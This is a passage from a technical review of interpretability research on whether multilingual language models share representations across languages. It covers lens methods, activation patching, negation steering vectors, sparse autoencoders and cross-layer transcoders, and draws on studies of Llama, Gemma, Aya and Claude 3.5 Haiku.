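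The classifier resembles the centroid analysis of Martins and Dunn but also takes account of how widely each language's vectors spread. At every layer, Bayazit and colleagues described each language by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$, estimated from at most 100 texts. A new hidden state belongs to language $k$ with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{N(h; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_l N(h; \mu_l, \Sigma_l)}$$

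where $N$ is the height of the distribution at $h$. This method never uses the unembedding matrix.

In word tasks like those of Wendler and colleagues, English words often kept a fairly high probability across the layers when Llama 2 translated between two other languages. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, a recent open model trained on a broad mix of languages. In Apertus, the target language also became the most probable at an earlier layer.

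Bayazit and colleagues next used exam questions in ten languages other than English and examined hidden states in the middle of each question. Because the lenses had to produce several words here, they generated short continuations from each intermediate state and ran a language identification program on them. The logit lens gave English far more probability than the tuned lens or the classifier, which both favoured the language of the question. The gap was largest in models such as Llama 3.1, where the continuations were still often English in the third quarter of the layers, while the classifier already favoured the question's language. In Apertus, both methods gave English little probability.

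Even the classifier did not follow one pattern across models:

| Model | Classifier's confidence in a single language | Languages it chose when it did not choose that of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | drops early, then recovers | English and others |
| Aya 23 8B | drops early, then recovers | English, for some of the layers |
| Apertus 8B | low until the late layers | almost only languages other than English |
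| OLMo 2 7B | high in nearly all layers | (few switches expected at such confidence) |

OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, learned mostly from English text, yet its hidden states for different languages remained well separated throughout. Training mostly on English therefore does not always lead to early mixing of languages.

Some of the classifier's switches may only reflect the similarity between related languages. If a Spanish question lies slightly nearer to the Portuguese distribution at one layer, the method records a switch away from Spanish, though the two languages may be hard to tell apart there. Martins and Dunn faced the same ambiguity with their Spanish and Portuguese sentences.

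Bayazit and colleagues also kept words that begin like their English translations, which Wendler and colleagues had removed. These words make the word-task results harder to interpret. Suppose the lens gives the token "animal" a probability of 0.9. English, French and Spanish "animal" all begin with that token, and Italian "animale" can too. Each of the four languages scores 0.9, which becomes 25% when the scores are scaled to add up to 1. The result would look like an even split among four languages, even though the lens gave 90% of the probability to a single token.

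The methods also continued to disagree during training. Bayazit and colleagues examined versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus saved between about 210 billion and 4 trillion tokens of training text, and the logit lens continuations rarely pointed to the same language as the classifier. Further training to follow instructions, which often relies on English examples, did not shift the estimates much toward English.

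### Why the methods disagree

The three methods use different parts of the same vector. The middle state (3, 0, 10) from the toy example can illustrate this if the third number now records the language of the text (10 for Chinese, −10 for English).

| Method | What it does with (3, 0, 10) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | compares it with the tokens, whose third number is zero | "flower", 95% |
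| Classifier | compares it with typical states for Chinese and English text | Chinese |
| Tuned lens | subtracts 0.3 times the third number from the second and sets the third to zero, giving (3, −3, 0) | 花, 95% |

These results are all correct because each method measures something different. The logit lens finds the word nearest to the hidden state, which is English in a model with an English bias. The classifier identifies the language of the input, which the hidden state can preserve in directions that no token uses. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from intermediate states, so it returns the word that the model is about to write.

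Each method also has a bias that can be mistaken for a finding. The logit lens always returns a token, even when no word expresses well what the state represents, as seems to happen in BLOOM. The classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 over the languages it includes, so it assigns even a state unlike any of them to the most probable one. The tuned lens can make a model appear to settle on its output language earlier than it does.

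A claim that a model "thinks in English" at layer 20 is therefore incomplete unless it names the method used. The logit lens provides good evidence that, in models trained mostly on English, intermediate states are often closer to an English word than to the word the model will write. There is much less evidence that the model literally translates its input into English and then translates the answer back. The steering results show that vectors derived from English affect output in other languages, but this is also consistent with the languages sharing a representation space.

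Bayazit and colleagues don't choose between the methods, because nobody can directly observe a model's intermediate language to check which estimate is right. They also did not alter any hidden states, whereas Dumas and colleagues did so with activation patching, which can change concept and language separately.

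## Copying hidden states between prompts

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. Researchers replace the state with one from another prompt and observe whether the answer changes. If a copied state makes the model answer in Italian, something in that state must cause the later layers to produce Italian.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt $S$ and save the hidden state at position $i'$ after layer $j$.
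2. Run the model on a different target prompt $T$ up to the same layer.
3. Replace the hidden state at position $i$ of the target prompt with the saved one, and leave all other positions as they are.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and record the probabilities of the next token.

In symbols, the third step is

$$h_i^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

Researchers repeat the copying at each layer. Both prompts normally run through the same model, because the coordinates of different models' hidden states don't correspond. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) copies states between models trained separately on different languages, but first rotates them to align the models' coordinates.

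### From "limone" to "libro"

Dumas and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B, numbering its 32 layers from 0 to 31. Their source prompt lists five German words with Italian translations, then gives "Buch" (book) and stops where the Italian word should begin. The target prompt does the same from French to Chinese and ends with "citron" (lemon). They copied the state at the last position, an opening quotation mark, and averaged the results over 200 such pairs of prompts. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

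| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | LEMON, from the target prompt | Chinese, from the target prompt |
| 12–16 | limone | LEMON, from the target prompt | Italian, from the source prompt |
| 17–31 | libro | BOOK, from the source prompt | Italian, from the source prompt |

"Limone" is not the correct answer to either prompt. At layers 12 to 16, the copied state seems to specify the output language but not yet the concept, so the later layers take the concept from the target prompt, where the word is "citron". From about layer 16, the source concept has also reached the last position, so copying the state transfers the whole answer.

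Before layer 12, the hidden state seems to mark only the place where an answer belongs. Dumas and colleagues checked this with source prompts that paired random words in random languages, so the model had no translation task to infer. Copying states from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 did not reduce the probability of the Chinese answer. When the random prompts used "@" instead of quotation marks, copying reduced that probability in the earliest layers, but hardly at all at layers 5 to 11.

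The "limone" phase was shorter or weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that the language and the concept arrive closer together in those models.

### Independent or entangled

Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations. If concept and language are independent, the model needs only one procedure per output language to express BOOK. If they are entangled, "Buch" leads to a German-specific version of BOOK, which needs its own mapping to each output language. Ten languages would require 10 procedures under the first explanation and 90 mappings under the second. Both explanations fit the table above, since in either case the model could determine the output language before the concept.

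The next experiment changed the concept without changing the language. Dumas and colleagues copied the state from the last token of "Buch" to the last token of "citron" at layer $j$ and every later layer, because the prompt's last position seems to take in the concept over several layers. The model then gave a high probability to the Chinese word for book, as long as the copying began no later than layer 15. Starting later didn't work, because the last position had already taken in LEMON. An entangled model could also produce this result, by mapping German BOOK to Chinese.

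To separate the explanations, they averaged the states for one concept over $k$ source prompts in different languages:

$$h_{\text{word}}^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_{\text{word}}^{(j)}(S_i)$$

If each state is a concept part plus a language part, the average is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(z_{\text{BOOK}} + z_{\text{language } i}\right) = z_{\text{BOOK}} + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language } i}$$

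Averaging preserves the concept part. In the earlier toy example for cosine similarity, Italian "libro" is (1, 0, 2, 0) and Spanish "libro" is (1, 0, 0, 2), so their average is (1, 0, 1, 1), which still begins with the numbers for BOOK. Dumas and colleagues expected the translation to get worse if concept and language were entangled.

Averaging hidden states over prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages raised the probability of the correct Chinese word above its level with a single German source. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words brought no such gain, so the gain came from the additional languages. The researchers compare the effect to a majority vote, in which a language whose word leads to a poor representation is outvoted. Averaging across languages also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5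 7B and Aya 23 8B.

This evidence has two problems. Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to write. The test may also fail to rule out an entangled model, because averaging harms such a model only if its mappings interfere with each other. Suppose the model represents German "Buch" as (1, 0) and Spanish "libro" as (0, 1), and each language has a mapping that adds the corresponding number to the Chinese word's score. Either word alone gives a score of 1, and so does their average, (½, ½). Independence is still the simpler explanation because it needs far fewer mappings, but overlap between the vectors from different languages would be stronger evidence.

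### Definitions of an averaged concept

The translation experiments measured only the first token of the answer. To test whether models can write longer text from an averaged state, Dumas and colleagues had them write definitions. The prompt listed words with their definitions, such as "apple" and "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ended with a new word. When the researchers replaced the states at that word's last token with the averaged states for another concept, the model defined the other concept.

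A separate program converted each definition into a vector and compared it with definitions from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. Definitions the model wrote from averaged states scored about as well as, or better than, those it wrote when given the word itself. Averaging over languages worked slightly better than copying from one language. This held for definitions in English, Chinese and French.

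States from translation prompts and states from other definition prompts gave similar results, so the shared representation is probably not specific to translation. However, the score measures general closeness in meaning, so a vague definition of a lemon as a yellow fruit would probably score well.

### What averaging improves

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2026) repeated the averaging experiment with stricter controls. It used EuroLLM 1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, and 398 nouns with human translations. The averages never included English or either language of the target prompt, which avoids the problem with Chinese, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole word matched. For most language pairs, the model translated a noun at least as accurately from its averaged state as from the word itself. The study also applied patching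 to versions of a model saved during training.

Another experiment used states from prompts that repeat an English word. These states should work best if the shared space is English. They did at first for English output, but for Chinese and Russian output they were no better than the averages over other languages, and sometimes worse.

In another control, the source and target prompts used the same pair of languages. Accuracy with patching was then equal to or lower than that of ordinary translation, and Körner and colleagues conclude that the copied states do not entirely overwrite the information from the target prompt.

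Native speakers then read the answers, and found that some of the apparent gains were changes of a different kind:

| Word | Ordinary translation into English | Translation from the averaged state |
|---|---|---|
| French "avocat" | avocado | attorney |
| Spanish "mañana" | morning | tomorrow |
| French "tour" | tour | tower |

"Avocat" means both avocado and attorney, so the first translation is not an error. Words for attorney in other languages don't usually also mean avocado, so averaging their hidden states leaves only the shared sense. Translating from the averaged state is therefore a slightly different task from translating the French word.

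For "tour", the model had copied the French spelling. It made the same mistake in ordinary translation with "coin" (corner) and "course", where the dataset expected "racing". The averaged state came from other languages, so it presumably contained little of the French spelling. "Tour" is an imperfect example, since "la tour" is a tower but "le tour" can mean a tour. Still, these cases suggest that the model can use a word's own hidden states to reach an answer through either its spelling or its meaning, and that averaging over languages weakens the influence of spelling.

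However, when the model translated French or Spanish words into English, it made more errors on the rarest ones with the averaged states than with the words themselves. Körner and colleagues suspect that the languages are poorly aligned for rare concepts. Incorrect answers were more often near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt", than unrelated words. In Russian, a larger share of the errors had the right meaning but the wrong grammatical form, probably because Russian nouns have so many forms.

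### Words these experiments left out

Dumas and colleagues took their concepts from a list of 200 everyday things that are easy to draw. They did not study concepts tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Körner and colleagues included more varied concepts, but only nouns. Verbs like "parlo" and "hablo" (I speak), whose forms also mark person and tense, remain untested.

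The rule against shared tokens affects Romance languages more. If one prompt asked for Italian and the other for Spanish, the researchers would have to leave out BOOK, so the experiments did not test whether a model can change the language of a close cognate while keeping its concept. Spanish and Italian words appeared in the source prompts, but in the main experiment the model had to answer in Chinese.

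Testing false friends could avoid this difficulty. A researcher could copy the state of "burro" from a Spanish-to-English prompt, where it means "donkey", to the same word in an Italian-to-English prompt, where it means "butter". The two vectors are identical at the embedding layer, so copying there would change nothing. If copying at some later layer made the model answer "donkey", the two meanings must have separated by then. None of the patching studies described here includes such a test.

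### Language and content in whole sentences

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, extended patching from single words to sentences. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction but badly in another, for example well into English from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri. They then copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. Both prompts end with the name of the output language and a colon.

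An improvement could mean that the state supplied the content of the sentence, or only that it pushed the model towards a particular language. To distinguish these, Qian and Scherrer compared four donors:

| Donor | What it consists of | Could it supply this sentence's content? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | the state from the successful prompt for the same sentence | yes |
| Shuffled | the state from a successful prompt for a different sentence | no |
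| Mean | the average state over all successful prompts | no |
| Difference | the average over successful prompts minus that over unsuccessful ones, added to the existing state | no |

The main model was gemma-3-4b, a Google model with 34 layers. In six of the comparisons, the successful prompt asked for English and the unsuccessful one for another language. Copying had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the output's overlap with the correct English translation, scored from 0 to 100, rose sharply with every donor. The gain over the unpatched output went from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled one. Since a state from the wrong sentence worked equally well, the state at layer 16 must have pushed the output towards English and carried little information about the sentence itself.

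The content became available one layer later. When both prompts asked for the same language, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.79 points at layer 17, while the shuffled donor made it 2.35 points worse. These effects are small, but Qian and Scherrer found a much clearer result with multiple-choice questions about short passages. They used questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Accuracy with the matched donor rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed near 0.25, the accuracy expected from guessing.

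The jump in reading comprehension shows when the answer reaches the last position, but not where the model computes it or when it understands the passage. The answer is one of four letters, and the correct letter is the same in every language. The state at layer 17 may therefore contain only the chosen letter, which the model could have worked out earlier at other positions.

### An English default

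The successful prompts ended with "English" and a colon, so the output may also have switched to English at layer 16 because the copied state contained that instruction. Qian and Scherrer call English a default because most other languages behaved differently. When the successful prompt asked for Chinese, Hindi or Russian, the output mostly did not switch until layers 22 to 24. When a prompt asked for Norwegian Nynorsk, the logit lens still gave common English function words a combined probability of 0.47 at layer 22, which fell to 0.03 by layer 33. But German switched about as early as English, so the early signal may favour widely used Latin-script languages, not just English.

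Copying the last state rarely changed the output language when the two languages were closely related. At most 12% of outputs switched from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian, compared with 44% from Khmer to Chinese. The estimate that a model settles on one of two related languages at layer 24 is therefore based on few successful switches, though the logit lens separated the languages at about the same layer. Italian and Spanish might be equally hard to switch between. Qian and Scherrer point out that when a switch fails, the information could still be present at other positions or spread over several layers.

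Changing selected sparse autoencoder features did not reproduce these effects. At the layers where copying whole states put 76 to 97% of outputs into English, changing the features left the share at 0 to 5%. A few dozen features captured nearly all of the difference between the related languages Nynorsk and Swedish, but changing them did not make the model switch languages. Features can therefore describe a language difference well without controlling the output from that position.

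The order was the same in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English happened gradually over layers 10 to 13. The matched donor already did slightly better than the shuffled one at layer 13, so Llama's first two stages are less clearly separate.

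### Which comes first

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, seem to contradict Dumas and colleagues on the order of language and content. They studied sentences such as "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is), in which a model has to recall a fact. They copied the state at the end of an English sentence into a sentence in another language and recorded the answer. With "France's capital is" as the English sentence, the results for two Spanish sentences can be summarised as follows:

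| What the copied state contains | "La capital de Alemania es" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing specific yet | Berlín | francés |
| the relation "capital of" | Berlín | París |
| the relation and the output language | Berlin | Paris |
| the finished answer | Paris | Paris |

The most informative result is the Spanish answer "París" to a question about France's official language. The copied state had changed the relation from official language to capital, but the model still answered in Spanish. In XGLM and EuroLLM, two models of the same general type as Llama, the relation therefore reached the last position before the output language did, and the finished answer came after both. The experiment also suggests that the models represent the subject in much the same way in every language, since a state built from an English question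 could be applied to "Alemania".

Fierro and colleagues contrast this with the finding that the output language comes first in translation, and Dumas and colleagues describe the two orders as opposite, but in both studies the output language comes before the answer. In the translation experiment, the language comes before BOOK, which is the content of the answer, while in the factual experiment it comes after the relation, which is part of the question. Both prompts in the translation experiment ask for a translation, so copying a state between them can't show when the model identifies the task.

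Qian and Scherrer found a more complicated order, with content emerging after the push towards English but before the model settles on most other languages. Their prompts contain whole sentences and their comparisons include languages that the models handle poorly, so a difference in timing is not surprising. Timing also depends on the type of model. In mT5, which first processes the whole input in a separate encoder, Fierro and colleagues found that the relation and the language arrived at about the same time, in roughly layers 15 to 21 of the decoder, the part that writes the answer. They suggest that the decoder does not need to draw in the relation early because the encoder's finished representations are available from the start.

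*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) provides the one result for a pair of Romance languages. It uses example translations to set the output language to French or Spanish, and reports that copying the state had little effect in early layers and worked only in later ones. At layer 30, the choice between the two languages was concentrated in 92 of 4,096 dimensions. Replacing only those gave an accuracy of 29.6%, so the other dimensions held much of what the model needed.

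When Fierro and colleagues recorded which language the model had answered in, they excluded answers spelled the same across languages, such as "Asia" in English and Spanish.

### Negation as a test of grammatical meaning

Nouns like "book" are a narrow basis for a claim about shared meaning. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested negation in six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Languages express negation in different ways. English uses "not", French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, Vietnamese uses "không" and Chinese uses 不.

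Their method adds a vector to hidden states instead of copying a state. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "Mon père ne taille pas le rosier" and "Mon père taille le rosier" (my father doesn't prune, or prunes, the rosebush). For each language they averaged the difference between the two states over $N = 150$ pairs:

$$d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_{\text{negative}, i} - h_{\text{positive}, i}\right)$$

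While a model translated a new sentence, they added $\alpha d$ to the hidden states of the source sentence at one layer. A positive $\alpha$ should add a negation to the translation, and a negative $\alpha$ should remove one. They counted a translation as a success only if it was in the right language and kept the rest of the sentence's content.

The vector computed from English sentences worked in all four languages. It added a negation in 48 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and language, and removed one in 77 to 99%. Random vectors of the same length never added a negation and removed one in at most 8% of cases. The English vectors also worked in more than 85% of cases on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian sentences in the three models tested.

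Vectors from French transferred less well in some cases, for example in Llama 3.1 8B, where the French vector removed only 43% of English negations. Nguyen and colleagues measured some vectors at the verb and others at the end of the sentence. A French vector measured at the verb "taille" could be less precise because the model has processed "ne" but not "pas" at that point.

In 44 cases, the models had translated a Chinese negation with a word such as "unwilling" instead of a word for "not". Subtracting the vector still reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example from "unwilling" to "want". The vector therefore seems to represent negative meaning and not just a particular marker. In three of the models, a single sparse autoencoder feature could also add or remove negations in all four languages, though less reliably for Vietnamese in Llama.

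These experiments also provide evidence, which averaging could not, that the languages' representations of negation overlap. If the representations were unrelated, the four vectors should be close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarities were between 0.48 and 0.82, while random vectors had a cosine of at most 0.06 with them. In Gemma 3 4B, the average similarity was initially 0.96, mostly because of one very large entry in each vector. Without that entry, the average fell to 0.64, but the success of the interventions hardly changed.

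Nguyen and colleagues mostly had the models translate into English, but they also tried translating from English into French. Adding the vector to the English sentence produced a negative French translation in 96 to 100% of cases, so the models themselves put the added meaning into its French form. The study does not test inflection in the same way. Negation changes what a sentence claims, while the ending of Italian "libri" or Spanish "libros" also has to agree with the words around it, so a shared vector for "plural" might not be enough to produce the right ending.

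## Features and neurons shared between languages

Activation patching replaces a whole hidden state, so it changes the concept, the language and whatever else the model has stored at that position all at once. Researchers break the hidden state into smaller units to find out which part does what. Some use the model's own neurons. Others train a second network to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of features, which are directions that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text or words for size. If one feature were active on "libro", "livre" and "book", and changing it changed the model's answers in all three languages, that would be fairly direct evidence of a shared concept BOOK.

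### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. It first computes how active each feature in its dictionary is for a given hidden state $h$, then adds up the active features' directions to rebuild that state:

$$a(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_f a_f(h)\, d_f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_f$ is its activation and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Training sets the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the directions and the two constant vectors $b$. The dictionary usually has tens of thousands of features, but the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all activations to zero, leaving at most a few hundred features for a researcher to inspect. Qian and Scherrer used two versions of $\sigma$. JumpReLU removes any activation below a threshold learned for that feature, while TopK keeps only the $k$ largest.

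In the earlier toy example, Italian "libro" was (1, 0, 2, 0) and Spanish "libro" was (1, 0, 0, 2), where the four positions stand for BOOK, LEMON, Italian and Spanish. A good dictionary would have one feature per position, so the autoencoder would represent the Italian word as BOOK plus twice Italian, and the Spanish word as BOOK plus twice Spanish. The BOOK feature would be active for both.

But a dictionary could also have one feature for the direction (1, 0, 2, 0), meaning "BOOK in Italian", and another for "BOOK in Spanish". It would reconstruct the words just as exactly, with one active feature per word instead of two. Because training favors having few active features, an autoencoder with enough room in its dictionary may learn language-specific features even if the model itself keeps concept and language separate. Finding a feature for "BOOK in Italian" is therefore weak evidence that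 the model entangles concept and language.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the difference $h - \hat{h}$ is the reconstruction error. Suppose the toy vector for Italian "libro" had a fifth number, 0.5, that recorded its spelling, and no feature covered that number. The autoencoder would still capture 95% of the vector's squared length (5 out of 5.25), but it would lose the spelling information. A researcher who looked only at the active features would wrongly conclude that the model had discarded the spelling information.

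The autoencoder's error is likely to be larger for languages that were rare in its training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues made this point in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* and trained their own feature dictionaries on equal amounts of text from each language. The information an autoencoder misses could also explain why Qian and Scherrer could switch a model's output language by copying whole states but not by changing selected features.

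### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes one layer but not how features in one layer lead to features in the next. A transcoder instead imitates the feed-forward step of a layer. It receives the same input as that step and learns to produce the same output by way of sparse features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

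$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, $z_\ell$ contains the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell$, and $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the estimated output of the feed-forward step in layer $\ell'$.

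Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced the model's feed-forward steps with a transcoder's 30 million features and added "error nodes" for each prompt to make up the difference from the original. They kept the attention steps and reused the attention patterns from the original run.

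With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on a later one can be calculated directly:

$$a = \sum_{s} f_s^\top J_s\, g$$

The vector $f_s$ is what the earlier feature adds at layer $s$, $g$ is the direction the later feature responds to, and the matrix $J_s$ describes how anything added at layer $s$ reaches the later feature's input. An attribution graph connects features by these influences to map how the model might get from the prompt to the answer. Researchers remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

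Attribution graphs contain error nodes that nobody can interpret, and they don't show why attention drew on one token rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

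One of these cases asks for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and stops at the opening quotation mark of the answer. The three graphs have the same main parts:

| Part of the computation | Shared between the languages? |
|---|---|
| Representing the size aspect of "small", "petit" or 小 | yes |
| Recognising that the prompt asks for an opposite | yes |
| Tracking the language of the prompt | no |
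| Promoting the concept LARGE | yes |
| Producing the word for it in the right language | no |

Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning, so the model does not rely on every shared feature equally in each language. In French, the model first had to assemble "contraire" (opposite) from several tokens before the shared features became active.

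Lindsey and colleagues then replaced one part at a time:

| Features they replaced | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "opposite" | "synonym", taken from an English prompt | a synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| "small" | "hot", taken from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| the language of the prompt | another language | the same answer in the other language |

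Features from an English prompt thus worked in French and Chinese. Dumas and colleagues had already changed concept and language separately by copying hidden states. This experiment does the same with a different method and also changes the operation separately. For the synonym swap, however, the researchers set the new features to six times their normal activation, and the answer changed only once they reached about four times. That threshold was similar in all three languages, which fits a shared mechanism, but the model never normally reaches such values.

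English still had a special role. The shared features for LARGE often had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to words in other languages, which relied more on language-specific features. The English quotation-mark features worked indirectly, by suppressing features that would otherwise have suppressed the English word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output.

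The English quotation mark most strongly suppressed a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses it in other languages, especially English. French "grand" and Spanish and Italian "grande" are cognates with nearly the same spelling, so the feature could depend on the language family or on tokens that these words share. The graph isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

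### Overlap, model size and length of text

To test whether the pattern is more general, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics with translations into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in a paragraph and compared the versions by Jaccard similarity, as Verma and colleagues did for neurons. As a baseline, they used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

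The overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, with the largest increases for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Shared spelling can't explain those increases, because Chinese uses a different script. The comparison covers only two models, though, and they may differ in more than size.

Spelling could explain some of the overlap between English and French. A paragraph about animal nutrition and its French translation both contain the words "animal" and "nutrition", while two unrelated paragraphs would share fewer words. The baseline therefore corrects for features that are active on almost any text, but not for cognates.

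Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later reported that the overlap increases with text length. Longer texts might activate more features by chance, or the model might need more text to build a representation of its topic. Anthropic compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences usually shared more features, even though they were not longer on average. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first. Both results favour the second explanation, though Anthropic describes them as preliminary. If they hold, "libro" and "livre" probably share fewer features as isolated words than at the end of a paragraph about books.

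### Models with less English, or none

Researchers can't change the training text of a commercial model, so they can't use one to test whether shared features depend on English. Harrasse and colleagues instead trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90% of the text, and the other four languages made up the rest in equal parts. For each mixture, they trained a 12-layer model on web text and a 4-layer model on simple stories. They also trained a model with no English. The larger models have about 178 million parameters, far fewer than most commercial language models.

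For each transcoder feature, they counted the sequences in each language that activated it and calculated the entropy across languages, much as Verma and colleagues did for neurons. They rescaled this entropy to a multilingual score, which is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The curve was similar for every mixture, including the one with 90% English, and the model without English had the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. A shared middle region therefore does not require English. Harrasse and colleagues also call it a property of the architecture, but the evidence for that is weaker because the 4-layer models had similar scores at every layer.

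A high score also does not guarantee a shared concept, because features for digits or punctuation could be active in all five languages too. A feature that responded to the spelling "international", which English, French and German share, would score about 0.68. The attribution graphs help because they show which features the model uses on a particular question. For a prompt such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers used multilingual features in all five languages. For articles and prepositions, the features remained mostly language-specific, which matches what Schut and colleagues found with the logit lens.

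In Arabic, layers 0 to 3 had to put split words back together before the model could work with their meaning. The researchers had trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of each language, yet it split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53. The Arabic pieces were also less meaningful. "Reading" became "read" and "ing", but the Arabic for "the radar" became "al-r", "ad" and "ar". When words were not split, features in layer 0 sometimes already linked translations across languages. The early layers may therefore be language-specific partly because of how a tokenizer divides words.

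Harrasse and colleagues found features that link the Arabic word "qalb" (heart) to an older sense of change, and take this as a sign that the model recovers deep etymological relations. But Arabic normally leaves out short vowels, so the words for "heart" and "turning over" are spelled the same, and the model may have linked them because they have the same tokens.

Weak shared features seem to explain some errors. When asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in most of the other languages. Adding those features, and weakening others that copied "men" from the prompt, produced the right answer. The researchers tried many strengths from 1 to 30 to find one that worked, so the experiment shows that the later layers can use the shared features, but not that their absence was the only problem.

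The output language depended on a small number of late features that are active on at least half of all tokens in their language. Switching off one language's features and adding another's made the other language's word much more probable, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes. Lindsey and colleagues had changed the output language through early-layer features. The two results are compatible because the late features get their information about the language from the early ones.

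Harrasse and colleagues also report that 77 to 84% of each language's characteristic features overlap with those of English. This is hard to interpret under their published definition, which counts a feature as characteristic of a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Two languages could then share a feature only if each accounted for exactly half of those sequences, so the percentages must come from some other calculation.

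### Number, gender and tense

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B and looked for features that represent grammatical number, gender and tense. They often found the same feature direction in many languages.

Earlier work had found neurons that languages share for grammatical properties, but one neuron often takes part in several unrelated tasks, so changing it affects those tasks too. Brinkmann and colleagues studied features instead to reduce this problem. When they removed only the multilingual features, the accuracy of classifiers for these properties fell nearly to chance in every language. If each language also had a separate feature for "plural", the classifiers could have relied on it instead. The researchers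 then used the multilingual features to make precise changes to the models' translations, which shows that the models use these features.

For Italian "libri" and Spanish "libros", this suggests that a hidden state has parts for the concept, the language and the plural, and that the two languages share much of the plural part. The model would then produce "-i" or "-s" in later layers.

Grammatical gender is more complicated because it belongs to the word, not its meaning. Italian "fiore", Spanish "flor" and French "fleur" are cognates that all mean flower, but the Italian word is masculine and the other two are feminine. A model could have one "feminine" feature for all three languages, but it could not activate that feature from the concept FLOWER alone, because it would also need information about the language or the word itself.

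### Neurons that move states towards the shared region

If middle layers hold shared representations and outer layers do not, some part of the model must move hidden states between them. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for neurons that do this in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They compared English with Italian, the only Romance language in the study, and with Dutch, Japanese and Korean.

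A feed-forward step adds a fixed vector $v_i$ for each neuron $i$, multiplied by the neuron's activation $\alpha_i$. Tezuka and Inoue measured whether each of these contributions moves a hidden state closer to a target point $C$:

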